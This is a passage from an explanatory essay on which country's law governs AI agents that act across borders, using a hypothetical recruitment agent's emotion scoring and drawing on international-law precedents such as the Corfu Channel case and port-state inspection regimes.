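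These candidates can point to different countries for a single hop. Suppose the skills platform asks applicants for a short video about their work, and its agent can score how excited each applicant sounds. The agent's software runs in Singapore and calls an American company's model, which is running in Japan that day. The AI Act's ban on inferring workers' emotions, which the Commission extends to recruitment, rules out such a score in the EU. Singapore, Japan and the United States have no such general ban.

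| Whose law the agent follows | Country | May it score excitement? |
|---|---|---|
| The place where its software runs | Singapore | Yes |
| The place where the model's server is | Japan | Yes |
| The model's developer | United States | Generally yes |
| The company deploying the agent | Singapore or France | Depends which company counts |
| The user who reads the score | France | No |
| The person affected | France | No |

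The server's location is the worst basis for choosing which law applies, because the law could change with the next call. Applying the law of the affected person's country fits EU practice best, because the AI Act already covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU. It also gives the applicant the protection she would expect at home. But one task may affect people in several countries, such as an applicant in France and a former colleague in Brazil who appears in the same video.

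An agent could try to follow the strictest law that might apply. In this case it would not produce the score, and nobody in Singapore or Japan would object. This approach fails when one country requires what another forbids, as when an American court orders a company to keep a file that a French regulator wants deleted.

The agent also needs the facts that determine which law applies. Kolt and colleagues suggest live location data, information about the user or deployer, and contracts that specify the applicable law. Location data could mislead the Singapore agent, because the request comes from a server near Paris even when the applicant lives in Brazil. A contract could choose Singapore's law for the platform's fees, but the parties cannot use it to escape the AI Act. A field in the delegation token giving the applicant's country would be more useful than either, because the employer already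 knows the country and could be penalized for getting it wrong.

Kolt and colleagues leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should decide which country's law an agent follows. A developer would be tempted to choose its own country's law, and a recruiter might choose whichever law allowed the score. Courts usually decide after the harm has occurred. Blycha and colleagues propose attaching to each agent a clause that applies the relevant statutes and court decisions as they stand when it acts. This could apply new law to agents quickly, but whoever wrote the clause would still have to choose the country.

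### What states owe each other

If the Singapore platform misused an applicant's video, France could complain to Singapore's government as well as to the companies. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies, academics and campaign groups, argues that international law already provides a basis for such complaints. Its *AI Agents & Global Governance* says that states must prevent cross-border harm and respect human rights when they use or regulate agents. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, an article about that work, says that a state arguably must take care when it lets people develop or run agents on its territory. The duty would cover harm to foreign companies and individuals as well as to foreign governments, whether the agent malfunctioned or someone misused it.

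In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory to harm other states. The case arose after two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel in 1946, and more than 40 sailors died. The court found Albania liable because it must have known about the mines and gave no warning.

The word "knowingly" makes the principle hard to apply to agents. Singapore's government would rarely know what one platform's software did with one video. The duty fits dangers a government has heard about better, such as a company whose agents keep breaking into foreign networks. Just Security accepts that an agent's acts are not directly attributable to a state, and that states are usually responsible only for harm they could foresee.

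The article also concedes that no central body enforces these duties. Political divisions often prevent the UN Security Council from acting, and companies' human rights commitments are voluntary. Albania refused to pay the compensation the court awarded Britain, and the two countries did not settle until 1992. An applicant in Paris is unlikely to get France to spend decades, or risk a trade dispute, over a video.

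Agreements on specific tasks seem more promising. France and Singapore, for example, could recognize each other's registers of the companies behind agents and promise to answer tracing requests before logs expire. Britain and the United States have already sped up requests for data through their agreement under the CLOUD Act. Such an agreement wouldn't help with an operator that moved to a country outside it.

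Shipping faced the same difficulty with owners who registered their vessels in countries that barely inspected them. In 1982 a group of European maritime authorities agreed in Paris to inspect foreign ships that called at their ports, and they can now ban ships with the worst records. A government could treat agents similarly by telling its banks, employers and hospitals to refuse agents and tools without a credential it recognizes. It wouldn't need the foreign operator's government to agree, though its own companies would lose access to any useful tool whose operator didn't get the credential.
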